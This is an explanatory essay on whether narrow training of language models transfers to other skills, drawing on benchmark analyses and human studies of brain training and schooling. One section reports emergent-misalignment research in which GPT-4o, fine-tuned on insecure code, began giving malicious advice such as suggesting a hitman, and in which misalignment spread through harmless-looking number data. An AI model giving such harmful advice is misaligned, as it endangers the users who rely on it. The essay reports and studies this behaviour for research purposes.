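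An average score can hide differences between models. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on mathematics problems of a different level of difficulty. Averaged over all levels, the models' scores were nearly identical, but the models trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones.

### Why scores on many benchmarks rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, coding, tool use and other abilities. A single factor explained 75% of the variation. If targeted training improved only one skill at a time, we might instead expect each model to be good at some benchmarks and bad at others.

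A factor is a number calculated for each model that predicts its scores on all the benchmarks. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. The loadings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and the average of their squares is the 75%. If two benchmarks have only the factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, which is about 0.81 for contest mathematics (0.870) and programming (0.926). Psychologists have long found a similar general factor in people's scores on mental tests.

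Such a factor would appear if practice in mathematics also improved programming. But it would also appear without any transfer, as long as developers who do more of one kind of training also do more of the other. Suppose every model starts with a score of 20 in both subjects, and each unit of practice adds 10 points in the practised subject and none in the other:

| Developer | Units of mathematics practice | Units of coding practice | Mathematics score | Coding score |
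|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 60 | 60 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation. If developer A now adds three units of mathematics practice, its model will score 60 in mathematics but still 30 in coding. The factor reflects how much each developer spent, not how mathematics practice affects coding.

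Developers improve many things at once, so a newer model usually has more pretraining, better data and more RL in several subjects. Larger and smaller versions of the same model also differ in all their abilities together. The general factor in benchmark scores is therefore useful for predicting a finished model's score on a new benchmark, but it is very weak evidence about transfer.

Haznitrama and colleagues also found an apparent exception to the general pattern when they gave ten models matrix puzzles as images. The best model solved 49%, compared with a human average of 81%, and the models' puzzle scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. None of the models was newer than early 2026, and newer ones may do better at reading images.

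### Benchmark scores and real work

The best way to tell whether a score reflects general ability is to measure performance on something developers were not targeting. For coding benchmarks, one such measure is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a change came from a model or a person. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

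The reviewers also rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human fixes. For example, if the reviewers accept a model's changes for 27 issues out of 100, its adjusted score is 27/0.68, or about 40%. The adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than the models' scores from the automatic tests.

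Some rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the fault. METR does not say that the models were incapable of better work, although the difference seems to be a clear case of score inflation. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the experiment, was in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. The models were clearly improving at more than passing the tests, though the developer may have trained for quality directly.

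A combined score also does not show how a model will do on a particular job. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of many benchmarks. But on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

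GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, confirmed the 100% score in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The difference of almost 30 points came from the software around the model, not from what it had learned in training. People who hold the narrow view can point out that a person needs no special set-up to play a new game, but the standard set-up may also have held the model back for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Even 70.3% is remarkable, because leading models scored under 1% in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Outsiders don't know how much developers had trained their models on similar games in the meantime.

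Results from inside a laboratory are also uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Developers train models heavily on coding, so even extensive practice in a subject does not make a model reliable at every task within it. These figures fit the view that each skill needs its own training, but some kinds of task may simply be harder, and human researchers are also better at some jobs than others. The overall rate doubled in seven months, which would be surprising if only benchmark scores were improving.

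### New problems and an obscure game

The strongest evidence against the narrow view comes from problems whose answers could not have leaked. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a leading expert up to about a day each. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

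Models have also solved open problems. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer as it grows. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the central algorithm of a separate refutation without human input. AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In early December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026).

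These results rule out leaks and tricks as the only cause of higher mathematics scores. A model can't look up a proof that no one has written, and habits learned from short-answer tests would not be enough to write one. But the results are much weaker evidence of far transfer. Mathematics is one of the subjects that developers train most, and they can now train on proofs directly because a computer can check them. The physics calculations are farther from competition mathematics, but they also use a lot of mathematics and have definite answers. We also don't know how many famous open problems the laboratories' models tried and failed to solve, though we do know how many physics problems the model failed.

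Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark that is farther from mathematics, based on a card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose a little-known game so that models were unlikely to have memorized it. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can take notes. Its score is the better of its last two attempts.

When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in July 2026, models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. (Astra had found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player had also done. Epoch AI then banned the card and now reports scores without it.)

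Models also became better at learning during the test. Epoch AI compared models' scores after ten attempts with their scores after two. In July, the extra attempts brought no measurable benefit. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models completed two or three more. This is evidence against the claim that models improve only at what they practised in training. But even though the game is obscure, developers may have trained these models on other games or on taking useful notes during long tasks. The human comparison group also had only 13 people.

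### Why a finished system can't isolate one kind of training

All these successes come from whole systems, whose performance depends on pretraining, several kinds of post-training, the time they have to think and the tools they can use. In mathematics, performance may also depend on many agents working together and on people choosing the problem. When a new system does better than the old one, any of these could be responsible.

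The parts can also affect one another. Suppose a developer releases a model that solves 90% of a set of physics calculations, compared with 50% for the previous one. The new model had more pretraining and also more RL on mathematics. If the developer had trained all four combinations, the results might have been:

| | Original pretraining | More pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| No extra mathematics RL | 50% | 65% |
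| Extra mathematics RL | 55% | 90% |

The mathematics RL adds 5 points to the original model and 25 to the one with more pretraining. But outsiders see only the 50% and 90% scores, which many other combinations of effects could produce. For example, more pretraining could have produced the whole rise, with mathematics RL adding nothing. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that interactions between pretraining and RL are realistic, since RL helped models more when they had learned more in pretraining.

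With five changes instead of two, testing every combination would require 32 models. Developers can't afford that for their largest systems. They run smaller comparisons to decide what to train on, but rarely publish them.

### An audit test for models

Klein and colleagues could detect score inflation because the state also had a second test, which schools had little reason to practise for. They recommended giving such tests regularly. AI benchmarking needs similar tests, along with a comparison that isolates the effect of one kind of training.

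A developer could make several copies of a nearly finished version of a leading model. Half would go through the usual post-training, and the other half would go through the same training with the competition mathematics replaced by an equal amount of varied other tasks. Most published experiments add mathematics to a small model that has had little other training. Removing it from a large model's training would show what it still contributes when the model has already learned to answer questions, use tools and check its work.

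An independent organization would write the tests after training had finished and keep them private. All copies of the model would first get a little practice at each test's format, and all would use the same software and thinking time. The tests would include new competition problems, proofs, physics calculations, an unfamiliar game and ordinary work. Experienced people would judge the ordinary work from a mixture of human and model submissions, as in METR's experiment.

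The organization would then divide the difference on each test by the difference on competition mathematics. Suppose the copies trained on mathematics score 20 points higher on competition mathematics, 12 higher on proofs, 5 higher in physics and 1 higher on ordinary work, with little variation between copies. The transfer would be 60% to proofs, 25% to physics and 5% to ordinary work. The developer could repeat the experiment with coding and then with office work to find out whether the transfer to ordinary work depends on the training subject. It would have to reveal only how the scores differed, not its training tasks.

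## Why people and networks might differ

Studies of people have found little far transfer. This is a reason to expect little in language models only if whatever limits transfer in people also limits it in models. People and models start with different knowledge and get very different amounts of practice, and training may change them in different ways.

### A few hours of practice and years of school

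Most people in the brain-training trials had already been through school. According to von Bastian and colleagues, many training programmes consist of 10 to 20 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes, or about 20 hours at most. Training a model on tens of thousands of problems may be more comparable to several years of school than to one of these programmes.

The psychologists Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 results covering 615,812 people. People who stay in education longer tend to have had higher IQs to begin with, so the review included only three kinds of study that try to separate the effect of schooling from this head start:

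| Who the studies compared | IQ points per extra year of education | Average age at the test |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in schooling policy | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The policy changes probably give the best evidence. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in where and when they grew up. Each extra year raised their scores on the army's intelligence test by about 3.7 points. The gains for children near the cutoff date are larger, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether those gains last into adulthood.

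The comparison of people with similar earlier scores is the weakest, because no test measures ability perfectly. Suppose that future university students are 10 IQ points ahead of other people at age 12, and that university has no effect on IQ. If chance affects the early scores enough that a 10-point difference in them predicts only an 8-point difference later, adjusting for those scores removes only 8 of the 10 points. The remaining 2 points look like an effect of university, equal to half a point per year over four years. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* raises this objection and finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for measurement error.

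A genetic study supports the middle estimate. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences associated with longer schooling, instead of school reforms, and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, per additional year of schooling.

These gains extended beyond school knowledge. In the policy studies, an extra year of school added 2.3 points on tests of reasoning, memory and speed that require no outside knowledge. Working-memory training is meant to improve the same abilities, but its average effect on them was about zero in studies with active controls.

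The difference in hours could explain this. If a school year contains 1,000 hours of lessons and raises IQ by 2 points, 20 hours of equally effective training would raise it by 0.04 points. The pooled trials of working-memory training could not rule out an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, or about one IQ point, so they could not have detected a gain of 0.04 points. The trials are evidence against the claim that brain training is a quick way to become more intelligent, but they provide little evidence about the effect of 1,000 hours of training.

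Training on mathematics gives a model an amount of practice closer to that of schooling. At five minutes each, the 47,000 problems in Huan and colleagues' experiment would take a person about 3,900 hours, or nearly four years of lessons. But school lessons cover many subjects, whereas these problems were all mathematics.

### General ability or separate skills

Schooling could raise scores on many tests by improving general ability or by improving several separate skills. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to distinguish these explanations using data on 1,091 Scots who had taken ten mental tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at age 11.

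A single general factor can summarize people's scores on cognitive tests, and another can summarize models' scores on benchmarks. If schooling raised the general factor in people, it should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor rose by 0.2 standard deviations, scores would rise by 0.16 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.08 on a test with a loading of 0.4.

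The researchers compared three statistical models. In one, schooling affected test scores only through the general factor. In another, it affected scores on individual tests directly. The third included both effects. The model with only direct effects fitted best. It linked schooling to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a verbal memory test. The three tests without a link all involved holding digits, letters or positions in mind, which is close to what working-memory training practises.

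Ritchie, Bates and Deary conclude that the benefits of schooling do not show far transfer to general ability. But one of their seven tests consisted of matrix puzzles, which have little in common with ordinary lessons. Improvement on those puzzles is far transfer in the sense of doing better on a dissimilar task, even if general ability stayed the same. School may teach many methods that each help on a few tests, as Thorndike's theory would suggest. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* mentions better strategies and test-taking skills as possible ways for school knowledge to improve reasoning and memory.

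The study can't settle the question. All three statistical models fitted the data well, and the final tests came more than 50 years after most participants had left school, so an early gain in general ability could have faded. The participants also differed little in schooling (mean 10.7 years, standard deviation 1.1). Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle it either, because most of the studies they pooled looked at individual tests.

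It is also unclear which part of a model's training corresponds to school. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might resemble the first 15 or so years of a person's life. If so, a base model has already had the equivalent of school, and RL on mathematics is more like a very long course of drills for an educated adult. Sutskever saw some similarities but said that pretraining has no real human counterpart. The results on schooling therefore show that long and varied study can have broad effects, but they don't show that RL on one subject will.

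### When training on code changes other conversations

Post-training adjusts weights that a model also uses for other tasks, so training on one subject can change its behaviour on all of them. This has caused forgetting in some SFT experiments. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger example.

They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave it SFT on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw and no explanation. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect. It also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model is one that behaves in ways its developers and users don't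 want, such as giving malicious advice.)

On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original experiment found only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

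Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The examples therefore had to contain flawed code and also imply something about the assistant's intentions. We would not expect a programmer who spent a month writing insecure code to start recommending murder, so this looks like a real difference between people and models.

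Even here, transfer depended partly on similarity to the training data. Betley and colleagues trained another model to continue sequences of numbers, using data from a model told to be evil. The newly trained model gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as its training data.

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in many models, with data such as bad medical advice, but some doubt how robust it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends on superficial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of the length of the responses.

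*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The test leaves out questions on the subject of the training and checks separately whether a model has simply become less capable. Misalignment did spread beyond the subject of the training, while copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none. Across eight models and 13 sets of training data, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

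### Why behaviour can spread without skill

The spread of bad behaviour from code to advice about marriage is weak evidence that skill at mathematics should spread just as easily, because GPT-4o did not have to learn anything new to give harmful advice. Its pretraining data contained plenty of crime, cruelty and bad advice, and earlier post-training had made the model unlikely to reproduce them. Training on insecure code made such answers more likely again. However, a better answer to a chemistry question often requires a particular fact or method, and changing how malicious the model is doesn't teach it one.

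Several experiments suggest that the training brings out something already in the model. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, process the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description. The differences followed similar patterns in four unrelated subjects, and the model had not yet had any harmful training.

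Nadaf then blocked these patterns during narrow training, and none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the block. Blocking random patterns had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, with no training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the blocked model also didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have done more than stop that behaviour from spreading. The experiment also used only one model.

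Two other papers support this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model can make it misaligned too, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A list of harmless numbers can't teach a model how to give harmful advice, so the second model must already have been able to give it.

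Good habits might spread in the same way, and they could raise test scores. Suppose a model works carefully on half its attempts and carelessly on the rest:

| | Careless attempts | Careful attempts | Half of each | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Chemistry problems solved | 10% | 40% | 25% | 40% |

If RL on mathematics makes the model careful all the time, its chemistry score rises by 15 points to 40%, although it has learned no chemistry. This is far transfer, and it would be useful to a chemist. But more mathematics training can't raise the score further by making the model more careful, because it is already careful on every attempt. Emergent misalignment makes the 15-point gain more plausible but is not evidence of any further gain.

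Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data spread misalignment more when it covered four subjects instead of one. Varied training might also spread good habits more widely, as people who think broad training generalizes better would predict, but the experiment did not test this.

### What the learner already knows

A child who learns from chess to check every possibility may still be unable to add fractions, because that also takes knowledge of common denominators. A language model has usually read about fractions, chemistry and the law before post-training begins, and may only need to use that knowledge better. The same new habit could therefore improve a model's work in many subjects but a child's in only a few. This is how RL could produce wide gains even if it only selects among strategies the model already has.

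Prior knowledge can also make learning narrower when it fits the practised task but not the new one. According to von Bastian and colleagues, the student who practised recalling digits was a runner, and he turned the digits into familiar running times. This raised his recall from 7 digits to 79 but did not help him recall letters.

Von Bastian and colleagues also describe a type of memory training that encourages people to try their strategies in different situations, and it did produce transfer. People may therefore sometimes fail to use a method that would work because they don't see that it applies. RL on one kind of problem also gives a model no practice at identifying other kinds of problems where a method applies.

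Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, measured how much general knowledge helps with a new idea. They trained small models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13 but left out every sum that used zero as a number, though the symbol 0 could still appear in answers such as 10. They had first trained some of the models on ordinary English text with mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals removed. The models failed on problems such as 3 − 3, with or without the English training. They did not have this trouble when the researchers left out a different digit.

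All the models improved after tens or hundreds of examples with zero. Earlier training on English cut the number needed by about half, but the models still needed examples. They were about the size of GPT-2, far smaller than current models, so their failure is weak evidence about what a leading model could discover. People didn't find zero easy either. More than 2,400 years passed between the Babylonians' first use of a symbol for an empty place and the first formal definition of zero as a number.

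The argument from prior knowledge has a limit even for a very large model. For example, a shop owner's suppliers may have habits that nobody has written down. On questions that depend on those habits, the model is in the same position as the child who has never seen a fraction.

### Whether models generalize worse than people

Sutskever holds nearly the opposite view, that models generalize much worse than people. He mostly has in mind how quickly and reliably people learn a new task once they start practising it. The training studies test a different ability, whether practice at one task improves performance on another that the person has not practised. So even if Sutskever is right and people show little far transfer, it doesn't follow that models show even less.

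A slow learner can still transfer a larger share of what it learns than a fast one. Suppose a person gains 20 points on a kind of puzzle after 100 examples, and 1 point on a distant task. A model needs 50,000 examples to gain the same 20 points, but gains 5 on the distant task. The model needs 500 times as many examples, but it transfers a quarter of its gain, compared with a twentieth for the person. Needing more examples matters when they are scarce, as in the shop owner's case, but much less in mathematics, where developers can generate as many as they like.

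Sutskever gives an example he credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun: a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But Sutskever also told Patel that by the age of five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive. The ten hours are therefore only the last part of a much longer preparation, just as 47,000 mathematics problems are only the last part of a model's training.

Sutskever's case rests more on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have helped people learn them. He and Patel both accept that models are already better than the average person at these subjects. The question is who learns them better, and Sutskever offers no measurements of that. He also allows that human neurons may do more computing than we think, so people's advantage could come partly from greater computing power.

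Sutskever's claim that people are more reliable than models has better support. Small models have failed when researchers changed the size of a grid or the goal peg in the Tower of Hanoi, changes that would hardly trouble a person who understood the puzzle. But people can also fail when a problem changes, as the market sellers in India did. The claim remains plausible but untested, because nobody has given people and models the same series of altered problems.

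### Which human findings carry over

The findings about people that apply best to language models concern testing. Practice can raise a score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure, and able people often choose the training that later gets the credit for their ability. Neither problem depends on how the learner's mind works. The idea that transfer requires a shared method also applies to language models, but mainly because experiments on models support it independently.

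The near-zero averages for chess and working-memory training are weak evidence about models because they come from short programmes whose learners often lacked the knowledge the distant task required. They do show that practising something difficult is not enough by itself to produce far transfer. The schooling studies make wide gains from long and varied training more believable, but they don't measure how large those gains would be for a model.

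Other human studies are useful mainly for their lessons about method. Researchers need active controls even though a model has no expectations about its training, because almost any training can teach it to answer questions. Training only one copy of a model per condition, as Domingues and colleagues did, also creates a problem similar to that of the small groups in the human trials.

Testing people and models on an invented subject, such as the laws and trading customs of an imaginary country, could settle much of what remains uncertain, because neither would know anything about it in advance. Researchers would train some copies of a model on mathematics and others on an equal amount of something else, then count how many worked examples each copy needed to answer 80% of new questions about the country correctly. They would also assign students by lottery to a year of extra mathematics or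 another course, then teach them the same material about the country.

If the copies trained on mathematics did better in chemistry but needed just as many examples to learn about the imaginary country, the training would have improved their use of what they already knew. If they needed fewer examples, it would have made them better at learning. Comparing the models with the students would also test Sutskever's claim directly, both on how many examples each needed and on how much the mathematics had reduced that number.
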